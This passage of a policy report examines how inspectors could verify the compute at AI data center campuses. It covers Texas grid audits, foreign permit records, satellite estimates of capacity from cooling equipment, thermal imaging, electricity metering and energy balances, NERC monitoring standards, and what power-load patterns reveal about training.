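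Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* that Abbott justified the order by pointing to data centers that had not answered a state survey on water and power use. Most operators had ignored the state's requests for water data, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. The audit is hard to ignore because a project that fails it cannot connect to the grid. But the order does not apply to data centers already operating, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*, and Cobler counted 335 of those in Texas.

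ERCOT divided the work into two reviews. One checks whether projects of 75 MW or more qualify for its current grid study. It covers 250 to 300 projects with 200 GW of future demand, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). The other is a survey on local community effects for projects of at least 25 MW, which is enough for about 8,000 recent chips. More than 400 data centers were due to receive it (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*).

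Much of the first review relies on the developer's word. The developer has to submit documents showing its right to the land, and the utility confirms the financial security. For equipment orders, construction contracts and the final customer, ERCOT accepts a signed legal declaration, although it can ask for the purchase orders and contracts. It can also inspect sites where developers have requested power before April 1, 2027. Developers also have to disclose substantially similar interconnection requests, which should reveal some of the duplicates in the queue.

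ERCOT planned to disqualify projects from the grid study if they did not respond to the first of the two reviews. For the community review, it planned to name projects that did not respond only in a confidential version of the report, so the public version would not show which projects had withheld information.

By August 10, companies including the developer Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara had already committed to the governor's standards, according to Patel (2026), in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*. ERCOT planned to file both reports by December 10, a week before a utility commission meeting. On December 7 the findings were still unpublished, though The Dallas Focal expected them later that week (*ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact*, 2026). It was therefore still unknown how many projects had passed and how much ownership information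 would become public. The audit had already caused delays. Utility Dive reported in August that ERCOT would miss its April 2027 deadline for the grid study.

### Records outside the United States

The European Union collects more than the US but publishes little about individual sites. Its rules require data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their energy use and other indicators every year. The threshold in Texas's community review is 50 times as high. The data goes into a European database, and the EU publishes totals by country. Permits can fill some of the gaps. For example, Ireland's environmental regulator publishes licence files for data centers with large banks of backup generators.

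In the Gulf, most public information about AI campuses comes from companies and governments that want to promote their projects. OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 announced a 1 GW data center in Abu Dhabi in 2025, as part of a planned 5 GW campus. State-owned utilities supply much of the region's power, and outsiders have no equivalent of an American utility commission docket where they can check such figures.

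Chinese authorities review the expected energy use of large projects before construction. Some provinces publish their decisions, which can include annual electricity use and the number of racks. However, coverage is uneven, and a notice may not identify the company that will use the chips. An international agreement that relied on public records would therefore treat its members unequally, so it would need to specify which documents each state must hand over.

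### What each record can establish

The table covers American records. Of these, only the federal plant data regularly contains measured output, and the measurements are taken at generators rather than data halls.

| Record | Facts it can establish | What it leaves open | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deed or lease | Plot boundaries, legal owner or tenant | Parent company, power, use | Deeds usually; leases often not |
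| Tax abatement | Project company, minimum investment, deadlines | Power, unless the agreement gives it | Usually |
| Interconnection request | Power wanted, location, planned dates | Whether anyone will build the project | Mostly totals |
| Air permit | Generators allowed, their capacity, often the owner | Machines installed, hours run, load without backup | Usually |
| Building filing | Number of halls, floor area, stage of construction | Whether servers are present | Varies by locality |
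| Utility board paper or docket | Substations, lines, forecast load | Actual load, often the customer's name | Partly redacted |
| Physical supply agreement | Plant that can feed the campus, contracted power | Power delivered at a given time | Rarely in full |
| Retail contract | Maximum demand, minimum payment | Actual use | Rarely in full |
| Financial power agreement | Generator and buyer, price terms | Any supply to the campus | Often announced, terms private |
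| Wholesale sales report | Seller, buyer, quantity, delivery point | Retail sale to the campus | Yes, outside most of the Texas grid |
| Federal plant data | Capacity and output of grid-connected plants | Which building used the power | Mostly |
| Securities filing | Leases, commitments, sometimes tenants | Figures for single sites at large companies | Yes, with redacted contracts |

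## Estimating a campus's size from imagery

Satellite images show what a company has built, while permits and contracts show only what it plans or is allowed to build. Outsiders can also get the images without the company's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite imagery routinely to evaluate what states tell it and to plan inspections (Wasil et al., 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). In images of a data center, the cooling equipment is usually the most informative feature. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the capacity to remove heat is a rough guide to how much power the chips can draw.

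### Recognizing an AI data center

From above, data halls and warehouses both look like large buildings with flat, pale roofs. Epoch AI distinguishes modern AI data centers from warehouses and factories by a combination of three features: cooling equipment on or around the building, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation. A building of the same size with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

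An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. A cooling fan 5.5 meters across is smaller than one pixel at 10-meter resolution but spans about 18 pixels at 30 centimeters.

| Feature | Appearance from above | Resolution needed | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land and new roofs | Bare soil, later a large pale rectangle | 10 m | Any big construction project |
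| Substation | Gray slab with transformers, thin steel frames and cables | 50 cm | A substation that serves a neighbor |
| Backup generators | Narrow boxes in a row beside the hall, without fans | 50 cm | Storage containers |
| Gas turbines | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | 50 cm | Large backup generators |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large, round fans | 50 cm | Dry coolers, which also have large fans |
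| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of small fans | 30 cm or finer | Backup generators, if the fans are not visible |

The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images at 10-meter resolution. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and the most recent and sharpest cost the most.

These features look different from country to country. Chinese substations often stand inside a plain rectangular building with cables coming out of it, and some in the United Arab Emirates are indoors because of the heat. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors too, so only their cooling towers are visible. An analyst who learned from American sites could easily overlook a foreign one.

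Cooling is the most distinctive of the three features because ordinary buildings of the same size need much less of it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) calculate in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 H100e give off about 10 MW of heat but fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. An array of towers beside a small building is therefore a strong sign of computing, though not necessarily of AI, since bitcoin mines and conventional data centers also need a lot of power and cooling.

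Imagery works best when the analyst knows roughly where to look. After Epoch AI read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, it searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, found large buildings and matched them to an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists considers imagery poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic.

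### Dating the construction

A series of images shows when a company cleared the land, laid foundations, put up the steel frame, finished the roof and installed the cooling and electrical equipment. In images taken before the roof goes on, the foundations may also show how many rows of racks the hall will hold, which later satellite images can't capture.

The Federation of American Scientists used such a series to check announcements about a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna Data Centers, planned 20 halls of 5 MW each and announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before supports this, showing the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed earth that became the start of a road.

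On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken on April 3 shows that the foundations were unfinished and much of the eastern part of the site was still bare ground. Eighteen days is very little time to finish the foundations and put up the frame of a 100 MW data center. Later images suggest that builders were still laying concrete slabs in late May and June, and show that the metal framework was only nearing completion in late August. The Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", so the images do not prove that the company lied, but they do show that its statement was not a reliable guide to construction progress.

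The company also changed its schedule. It first said the data center would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, which would have been unusually fast for a project of this type. In April 2025 it gave December 2026 as the completion date for an "initial project phase".

The start of operations is harder to date from imagery, because installing and testing servers changes little on the outside. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the first building's cooling equipment and generators looked complete from above in September 2025. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* dates the start of operations to April 2026, almost seven months later, based on a Microsoft announcement.

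Without an announcement, analysts must use rules of thumb. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* assumes that a building becomes operational five months after its roof is finished. Two buildings there had roofs in an image from June 2026, but the equipment around them was still under construction, so Epoch AI added another four months and counted them as operational from October 19. This raised the site's estimated IT power from 910 to 1,037 MW, although the most recent image was more than four months old. An inspector who saw the new total would need to know that 127 MW of it depended on an assumed date.

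Companies also remove equipment. At Colossus 1, SpaceXAI began replacing air-cooled chillers with cooling towers in 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lowered its estimate from 340 to 268 MW in September, during the changeover, and restored it in November. By February 2026, all the old chillers had been disconnected or removed. A single image taken during the changeover could have misled an analyst about the site's lasting capacity.

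### From cooling units to chips

Once analysts have identified the cooling equipment, they can use it to estimate computing capacity. Epoch AI does this in five steps. The invented example below uses a hall with 60 identical air-cooled chillers.

1. **Estimate the capacity of one cooling unit.** Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that capacity is closely related to the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit. It has separate models for chillers and cooling towers. Suppose that the model gives 2 MW for each chiller, or 120 MW for all 60.

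2. **Convert cooling capacity to IT power.**

   *IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

The overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling system must also remove. With an overhead of 1.2, the hall has 120 ÷ 1.2 = 100 MW of IT power.

3. **Convert IT power to facility power.**

   *facility power = IT power × peak PUE*

   At a peak PUE of 1.4, the hall needs 140 MW. At 1.2, it needs 120 MW.

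4. **Estimate the number of chips.**

   *number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)*

Multiplying the two overheads gives a ratio of 1.74 between IT power and chip power. If each chip draws 1.2 kilowatts, the hall can power 100,000 ÷ (1.2 × 1.74), or about 48,000 chips.

5. **Convert chips to H100e.**

   *H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)*

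   A chip that performs 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the hall has roughly 121,000 H100e.

The fourth step requires knowing the type of chip, which satellite images can't show. Epoch AI usually infers it from data on which companies own which chips, assuming that a chip goes into service about three months after its sale. For a Google data center that opened in early 2026, for example, it assumes a mixture of the two latest generations of Google's own chips. This method is reasonable for a company with well-documented purchases, but it would be much less reliable for one that had stockpiled chips or bought them secretly, which an agreement on compute would have to take into account.

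If a company has disclosed how many chips it uses, analysts can run the calculation in the other direction:

*IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead*

Epoch AI puts more trust in estimates based on chip counts, but it seldom has those counts. When it does, it can check the two methods against each other. A SpaceX filing implied that Colossus 2 had about 946 MW of IT power in June 2026. Epoch AI estimated that the site could support about 850 MW based on its cooling equipment and about 900 MW based on its gas turbines, both within about 10% of the figure from the filing.

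### A check against a permit in Omaha

A satellite image of one building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters in diameter. Epoch AI's model estimates their combined capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower.

A permit document puts the towers' capacity at 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat removal:

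*144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW*

The model's estimate is less than 1% below the permit figure, which is good evidence that analysts can measure this type of tower from orbit. But the permit figure is also a nominal capacity, and the heat a tower removes in practice depends on the weather, water temperature and fan speed.

The match also does not confirm how much power the servers use. An inspector who converted the towers' 210.5 MW of cooling directly into IT power, using a cooling overhead of 1.2, would get 175 MW. That is more than twice the 79 MW that Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives for each building. The gap may exist because Google installed much more cooling than it normally needs, either as backup or for the hottest days.

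### How large the errors are

Epoch AI could check its model against a known cooling capacity in only two cases, and both estimates were almost exactly right. In other cases, it compared the model's results with an indirect reference, such as IT power estimated from the number of chips, and they were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. For a site with a reference value of 300 MW, that range is 231 to 354 MW.

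This range probably overstates the model's accuracy somewhat, because the largest error was higher before Epoch AI adjusted the model, partly using the same reference data. A fairer test would use sites that were not used in the adjustment. Based on product specifications, true cooling capacity could also be anywhere from half to twice the modeled value, depending on operating conditions, although Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice.

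Epoch AI's wider error range is therefore the safer one for an inspector to use. It puts 80% of estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. If a site is estimated at 300 MW, there should be an 80% chance that the true figure is between about 214 and 420 MW, so the estimate could not show whether the site complied with a treaty limit of 350 MW.

Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much bigger error. A cooling tower that evaporates water can remove far more heat than a dry unit with similar fans. When Epoch AI initially analyzed the first building at Fairwater in Wisconsin, it mistook the cooling equipment for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW. It later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which do not evaporate water. Its current estimate is 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the original.

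Epoch AI doubted the 1.5 GW estimate because it was unrealistic for a building of that size. Analysts can make the same check elsewhere by comparing power with floor area, but it will catch only extreme errors. If the wrong model had given 600 MW, the result might have seemed plausible.

Projections for unfinished sites are even less certain. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* projected that the Wisconsin site would have four buildings and use 3.3 GW by late 2027, but warned that this was more speculative than its other estimates. Microsoft then changed the design. By July 2026, Epoch AI expected 11 buildings with 2.26 GW of IT power in 2028, and could see in the images that Microsoft had regraded the land for the new plan.

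### Buildings without visible cooling

The cooling method does not work for some of the largest sites. According to Epoch AI, the standard Amazon data center has no obvious fans outside, although it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. New Carlisle, the second-largest site in Epoch AI's December ranking, consists of these buildings, which use direct air cooling.

Epoch AI therefore relied on other evidence at New Carlisle. Images of roofs and generators helped it decide which buildings were finished. In October 2025 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which was consistent with the seven buildings then operating. Epoch AI attributes 398 MW of IT power to those seven buildings, or about 57 MW each, and used the same figure for each of the next nine. For the buildings still to come, it took the power capacity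 from an air permit.

These estimates are reasonable, but they depend much more on Amazon's statements than estimates for a site with visible chillers do. If Amazon had said nothing, outsiders could still have counted the buildings and generators but would have had little basis for estimating how many chips were inside. Epoch AI expects such air-cooled buildings to become less viable as chips are packed more densely. For now, an agreement that relied on cooling equipment alone would miss more than a gigawatt of computing at a single campus.

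When cooling equipment isn't visible, substations can provide another estimate. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Memphis utility said a planned substation at Colossus 1 would have a capacity of 150 MW. A later substation there looked about the same size in satellite images, which suggested a similar capacity, and the utility's announcements supported that figure. Because substations often have spare capacity, they are better for setting an upper limit on a campus's power use than for estimating it.

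### Why power does not fix compute

Even if IT power were known exactly, computing capacity would remain uncertain, because some chips do much more computation per megawatt than others. The table gives computing capacity per megawatt for four large sites and two buildings in Omaha, calculated from Epoch AI's estimates. The Colossus 2 figures are from Epoch AI's December overview, and the Abilene figures are from its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

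| Site or building | Chips | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha, Building 1, opened 2024 | Google TPUs | 79 | 40,000 | 510 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium2 | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 1 | Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | 340 | 276,000 | 810 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200, B300 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia B200, B300 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
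| Omaha, Building 5, projected for 2028 | Not yet known | 79 | 401,000 | 5,080 |

The two Omaha buildings show how quickly the ratio can change. Epoch AI gives them the same IT power but expects the later one to have ten times the computing capacity, because its chips will be about four years newer. The 2028 figure is a projection and could easily be wrong, since construction of that building had not begun in May 2026. But some increase is almost certain, because each generation of chips has been more efficient than the last.

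The ratio can also vary within one building. At Colossus 1, the first 200,000 chips were Nvidia H100s and H200s, which provided about 200,000 H100e on 278 MW, or 720 per megawatt. In July 2025 the company added 30,000 newer B200s, which provided another 76,000 H100e on 62 MW, or about 1,230 per megawatt. If the company replaced all the older chips with B200s and kept the power the same, the site's capacity would rise by about half, to more than 400,000 H100e, but the cooling equipment might look the same from above.

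The two sources of uncertainty multiply. Suppose an analyst estimates a site at 300 MW of IT power and does not know whether it contains H100s or B200s. If the estimate is exactly right, the site has between 216,000 and 369,000 H100e. If the power could also be off by a factor of 1.4, the range widens to about 154,000 to 517,000. Knowing the chip type would narrow the range considerably, but the analyst would need purchase records or an inspection to learn it.

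All these figures assume the operator has filled the hall with AI chips. A hall may have empty racks or ordinary servers, as with the buildings Epoch AI removed from its total for Prometheus.

### The dispute over satellite imagery

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study computing power in AI policy, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of compute. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they reasoned that analysts can hardly determine the number of chips, their type or the power they consume. The Federation accepts that cameras can't see chips through a roof, but argues that images can still provide an independent check on construction and visible infrastructure, and support broad estimates of capacity.

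Heim and Pilz are right to doubt that imagery can reveal a site's type of chip or its power consumption. Even in the best current estimates, analysts infer the type of chip from other sources. An image can show how many fans a chiller has but not how fast they are turning, so a site with 300 MW of cooling may be using 200 MW or nothing. Their doubts seem too strong about how much power a site *could* use. Epoch AI's later results suggest that analysts can usually estimate this capacity to within a factor of 1.4 if the cooling is visible and they have identified it correctly. They can then use the capacity to estimate the number of chips, though with a wider margin of error.

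The Federation makes a convincing case for using imagery to check claims about construction. At Ajman, free or inexpensive images were enough to cast serious doubt on a company's claim, without any knowledge of the chips. Its case for using imagery to estimate capacity is weaker. For Colossus 1, it cites Epoch AI estimates of about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. A range that wide can distinguish a large campus from a small one, but it cannot show that a declared capacity is accurate. Both case studies also involved well-known sites with plenty of other documentation.

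Sources also disagree about whether a company or state could hide the evidence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that the massive chillers at these sites are hard to conceal. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a state could fairly easily hide the difference in cooling between an AI data center and an ordinary one. The two claims are mostly about sites of different sizes. Scher and Thiergart discuss clusters of about 5,000 chips that use around 6 MW, while Epoch AI mainly describes campuses that use hundreds of megawatts. The operator of a gigawatt campus could put a roof over some of its chillers, but the chillers would still need a lot of air, and the construction would be visible.

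Scher and Thiergart also argue that inspectors should track the chips themselves from the factory onward, because data center inspections will end up focusing on chips anyway. Tracking would give a campus account the chip counts that images lack. An inspector could compare the number of chips delivered to a site with the number its cooling could support, and ask for an explanation if the site had far more cooling than its declared chips required.

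### What drones and thermal images add

Drones and aircraft can take much sharper pictures than satellites, showing details of a few centimeters, and can photograph equipment from the side. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal imagery to identify the exact type of cooling and power equipment and to tell when a data center is operating. A side view might have prevented the mistake at Fairwater, because cooling towers and dry condensers can look similar from above.

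Drones can still photograph only the outside of the building. They also need access to the airspace, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, and a state with something to hide can refuse it. Satellites don't need this permission. A negotiated agreement could give inspectors the right to fly drones over declared campuses, perhaps along fixed routes to protect commercial secrets.

Thermal cameras record heat instead of reflected sunlight, so they can help show whether equipment is running. In December 2025, the British company SatVu (2025) published a 3.5-meter-resolution thermal satellite image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. According to SatVu, the image shows which rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards were active. An inspector could use such an image to check a declaration that half of a campus was not yet in use, or to see whether a hall an operator had promised to shut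 down was still warm.

SatVu, which sells these images, published this one without power measurements from the site, so the image is not evidence that analysts can convert heat into megawatts. A pixel 3.5 meters wide is also too coarse to separate the small fans on a chiller. The image captures one moment, and an operator who knew when the satellite was due could reduce the load for a few minutes. Repeated images at unpredictable times would make that harder. SatVu launched another satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imagery of working data centers as a subject for future research. A useful first study would compare a series of thermal images with meter readings from the same site to find the smallest change in load an analyst could detect.

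## Metering the electricity that crosses the boundary

Electricity meters measure how much power a campus actually uses, and a good utility meter is accurate to well within 1%. Cooling equipment gives only a rough estimate of how much power the campus could use. However, an inspector can't read a meter unless the utility or the operator cooperates.

### The energy balance

Over any period, the electricity a campus uses has to equal what it receives and generates, minus what it sends out or stores:

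*site consumption = grid imports + on-site generation − exports − increase in battery charge*

Power that arrives over a private line counts as an import, even though it doesn't come from the grid. The table shows the calculation for one hour at an invented campus that uses 340 megawatt-hours (MWh). The last column gives the result if the inspector leaves out that term.

| Term | Amount (MWh) | Instrument | Result without this term (MWh) |
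|---|---|---|---|
| Grid imports | 250 | Utility meter at each point of interconnection | 90 |
| On-site generation | 120 | Electricity meter at each generator, with a gas meter as a check | 220 |
| Exports | 20 | The same utility meters, if they record both directions | 360 |
| Increase in battery charge | 10 | Meter on the battery's connection and a reading of its charge | 350 |

Leaving out the turbines omits more than a third of the consumption. The battery matters less over a month because its charging and discharging nearly cancel out, but over a few minutes a large battery could power a whole data hall while the grid meter shows no change.

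A gas meter gives a rougher figure than an electricity meter because the inspector has to know the turbines' efficiency:

*electricity generated = energy in the gas burned × efficiency*

A turbine that is 35% efficient burns about 286 MWh of gas to generate 100 MWh of electricity. If the inspector knows only that the efficiency is between 33% and 38%, the same gas reading could correspond to an output of 94 to 109 MWh. This estimate is too imprecise for the main account, but it can expose a generator meter that reads half the true output. Gas meters are also useful because they usually belong to the pipeline company or gas utility. Diesel generators need their own meters and fuel records.

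The balance has a weakness that the table doesn't show: it gives a plausible answer even when someone has hidden a supply. An inspector who had never heard of the turbines would simply conclude that the campus used 220 MWh. To notice the mistake, the inspector needs a separate measurement of consumption from meters on the halls and the cooling equipment:

*unaccounted energy = calculated consumption − metered use inside the site − normal losses*

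If those meters add up to 335 MWh and normal losses are 5 MWh, the result is 220 − 335 − 5 = −120 MWh. A negative result means that the site is using more electricity than the declared supplies provide, and here the 120 MWh shortfall equals the missing turbines' output. A positive result would point to an undeclared load or unusually high losses. But if a hidden generator feeds a hidden hall, both sides of the account omit the same energy and the result doesn't change, so someone has to trace the wiring to find them.

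### Recorders that grid rules may require

American grid rules may soon put more instruments at the boundary, for reasons unrelated to AI policy. NERC, the grid reliability body, has written three standards for large computing sites. The details here come from Meier's summary of the August 2026 drafts.

CLO-003 deals with monitoring. It requires three kinds of recorder:

- Sequence-of-event recorders log when circuit breakers open and close, including those for on-site generation that the data center's owner also owns.
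- Fault recorders capture voltage and current in fine detail during a short circuit or similar disturbance.
- Dynamic disturbance recorders follow the slower changes in the electrical supply before, during and after a disturbance.

The fault and disturbance recorders go on the high-voltage side of the main transformer, or at the common point of connection, and measure each of the three phases of the supply. The transformer's owner, either the utility or the data center, has to install them. The responsible company also has to synchronize the clocks, provide data on request and restore a recorder that fails. Some of the standard's language comes from an existing standard on disturbance monitoring, according to Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in most of Texas.

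A recorder on the main transformer is well placed for a compute inspector because it captures all the electricity the transformer passes on to the site. However, it misses electricity from turbines on the site's side of the transformer. The breaker log would show when a turbine connected but not how much it generated. These recorders are also meant for analyzing disturbances, so an inspector would still want an ordinary energy meter for the monthly total.

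CLO-001 requires owners to report a site's share of IT equipment and its expected uses. Besides regular updates, owners must send new data after commissioning and after any "qualified change". The regional grid planner must define that term and publish the definition. If the definition included large hardware replacements, an inspector could learn of one within months. But the data is self-reported, and an owner could accurately report "AI training and deployment" for years without revealing anything about a particular model.

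Under CLO-002, which covers day-to-day operation, grid operators would specify the data they need from each site, including data for real-time monitoring, and the sites would have to supply it. This is probably the most useful of the three for an energy account, but the data would go to the grid operator, so an international inspector would need a separate right to see it.

Initial ballots on the standards ran from September 9 to 18. The standards passed their final ballot in October and went to NERC's board, according to *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (Patel, 2026). A NERC standard normally needs a weighted two-thirds majority, so industry support was fairly broad. Patel reported that PJM also submitted a proposal to FERC in November, the same month as NERC's filing.

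FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) also requires a work plan by March 1, 2027 for a second phase of rules, which should cover how well data centers stay connected when the voltage dips. Meier's summary lists two open questions for that phase: where to measure a site's performance and how to treat its cooling load. Both would also come up in a compute agreement. As a stopgap, NERC (2026) drafted an alert in April with recommended actions on monitoring, modeling and controlling computational load.

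### The Dominion event of July 22, 2026

A broken power line in Virginia shows how much grid instruments already record. At 7:56 a.m., a conductor pulled free from its sleeve on a 230-kilovolt line in Dominion's area, probably because badly tightened bolts had let the joint overheat. The protection system isolated the fault within two to three cycles, or about 0.05 seconds, as intended, but the disturbance still made nearby data centers switch to backup power.

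The switch removed so much demand at once that the grid's voltage rose, and the high voltage caused more data centers to disconnect. The data centers returned to the grid within 30 minutes. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents preliminary measurements from PJM and Dominion, including a timeline to the second, the voltage at named substations and the grid's frequency, which rose to 60.092 hertz from its normal 60. Dominion also found that one data center had fed current back into the fault, so Dominion's instruments could identify a single site and the direction of flow.

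It was the largest such event PJM had seen. Similar events in July 2024 and February 2025 involved about 1,500 megawatts (MW) each.

An account based only on grid imports would have badly undercounted the servers' electricity use that morning. About 3,800 MW of demand disappeared from the utility's meters, but the servers presumably kept running on backup power. If all of that demand had stayed off the grid for the full 30 minutes, the account would have missed about 1,900 MWh. Meters on the backup generators and batteries would have recorded the missing electricity.

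The measurements also disagree about the size of the loss:

| Measurement | Before (MW) | After (MW) | Load lost (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM's whole system | 99,984 | 96,205 | 3,779 |
| Dominion's zone | 17,448 | 13,579 | 3,869 |
| Dominion's two recorded losses added together | – | – | 2,970 + 1,099 = 4,069 |

The highest and lowest figures differ by 290 MW, about as much as the first two buildings at Stargate Abilene can draw. Some difference is expected, because other customers' demand also changes from minute to minute and the findings are preliminary. Timing may also contribute. Dominion's log records the second loss at 7:57:40, but PJM's data shows the whole drop of 3,779 MW by 7:56:45. An inspector comparing two sets of meters would have the same problem, so CLO-003's rule on synchronized clocks would be useful for inspections as well as grid stability.

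Owens, who runs an energy data platform, describes how outside sensors belonging to the company Ting Labs also recorded the event's rise in frequency and effects on voltage across the eastern US grid. But this wouldn't work for monitoring one campus. If frequency changes in proportion to lost load, a 100 MW hall switching off would raise it by only about 0.0024 hertz, and normal fluctuations are several times larger.

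Utilities can get better data from their own meters, but they often publish only area totals. Dominion puts the maximum data center load at 4,248 MW in its Loudoun County cluster and 2,186 MW in Prince William County. Each cluster contains many companies' sites, and their peaks don't coincide, so these figures cannot substitute for campus accounts.

### How much a meter error can hide

For a campus that draws 1 gigawatt (GW), a 1% error is 10 MW. If all of it were IT power, it could support roughly 12,000 H100e at Abilene's ratio of computing capacity to power. More realistically, some of it would go to cooling. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 7.1 MW would be IT power, enough for about 8,800 H100e. That is equivalent to over 3,000 of the newest chips, enough to count as large-scale computing.

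Those chips could do a lot of work. If they ran for 100 days at 40% of their peak rate, they would perform:

*8,800 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ operations*

That is six times the training compute above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

The smallest hidden load an inspector can reliably detect is larger than the typical error. Suppose the inspector compares the calculated consumption with the meters inside the site, and errors give the difference a standard deviation of 10 MW. Errors alone would produce a gap of more than 16 MW about 5% of the time, so the inspector might investigate only gaps above that level. A hidden load of 16 MW would then escape detection half the time. A load would have to be about 33 MW, enough for around 11,000 recent chips with their cooling, to have a 95% chance of being caught.

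The best utility meters have errors of about 0.2%. A meter can't connect directly to a high-voltage line, so it relies on two transformers to scale down the current and voltage, and each typically adds an error of up to 0.3%. If the three errors are independent, they combine to about 0.5%, so using these instruments would halve the limits above.

Using several meters reduces the overall error only if their individual errors are independent. Four meters that each measure 250 MW with a 1% error have a combined error of about 5 MW if some read high and others low. If a common calibration mistake makes all of them read 1% low, the error is the full 10 MW. Averaging over a year reduces random errors but not a constant bias. A cheater would therefore prefer a small, steady bias in every meter to large errors in one.

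Ordinary variation in power use is a much bigger problem than meter error. A 1 GW campus running at the typical 60–80% of capacity would use 600–800 MW on average. The 200 MW difference is 20 times the meter error and enough to power about 65,000 recent chips. A forbidden training run of that size could happen without pushing consumption outside the normal range.

Weather adds to the variation. If the servers use 600 MW and a hot week raises the ratio of total to IT power from 1.20 to 1.25, the campus draws another 30 MW without doing more computing. An inspector can correct for this with temperature records and meters on the cooling equipment. It is much harder to correct for changes in how busy the servers are, because that requires records of what the company was running.

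Whether metering is enough depends on the rule an inspector is checking. If the rule caps a campus's annual electricity use, the inspector needs only the total, which a meter can measure to within 1% however much consumption varies. But if the company has promised to run only permitted work, meter data can at most show that its account of its activity is possible, because almost any mixture of permitted and forbidden work is consistent with the same total.

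### Load shape as evidence of workload

The pattern of consumption over time might reveal more than the total, because training and serving users draw power differently. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips work in step. They calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange results, and repeat this cycle every few seconds. The whole run may also pause briefly to save its progress. When chips serve users, millions of separate requests start and finish at different times, which smooths out the short swings, but demand still rises and falls over the day.

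Measurements support this distinction, at least for clusters that do one kind of work. Microsoft researchers reported in 2024 that power in the company's training clusters could change by more than a third of capacity within two seconds, while the largest such change in clusters serving language models was less than a tenth. That year, Meta also described swings of tens of megawatts while training its Llama 3 models. An instrument taking several readings a second at a substation would easily detect swings that large. A utility meter that records a total every 15 minutes would miss them, although it could still show the daily cycle of user demand.

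But the researchers already knew what those clusters were doing, and nobody was trying to disguise it. On a mixed campus, a training run may account for a small part of the load, and the power swings of several runs with different rhythms can partly cancel out. Training now also includes reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. It uses much of its computing to generate answers, so its power use can look a lot like serving users. A steady load is therefore weak evidence that nobody is training a model.

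Operators also have legitimate reasons to remove the signal. Rapid swings can damage equipment and disturb the grid, and engineers have several ways to reduce them:

- Batteries or capacitors supply power during the peaks and recharge during the dips. Nvidia says that energy storage in the power supplies of its GB300 racks can cut peak demand on the grid by up to 30%.
- Chip settings limit how quickly power rises or falls and keep it above a minimum.
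- Software gives idle chips pointless calculations so that they keep drawing power.

Batteries hide the swings from instruments on the grid side, but a meter between the battery and the servers still records them, which is another reason to measure the battery separately. The other two methods change what the chips draw, so no electricity meter can recover the original pattern. They waste some energy, but that is unlikely to deter an operator with something to hide. Grid operators want smoother loads, so an inspector couldn't treat smoothing as suspicious.

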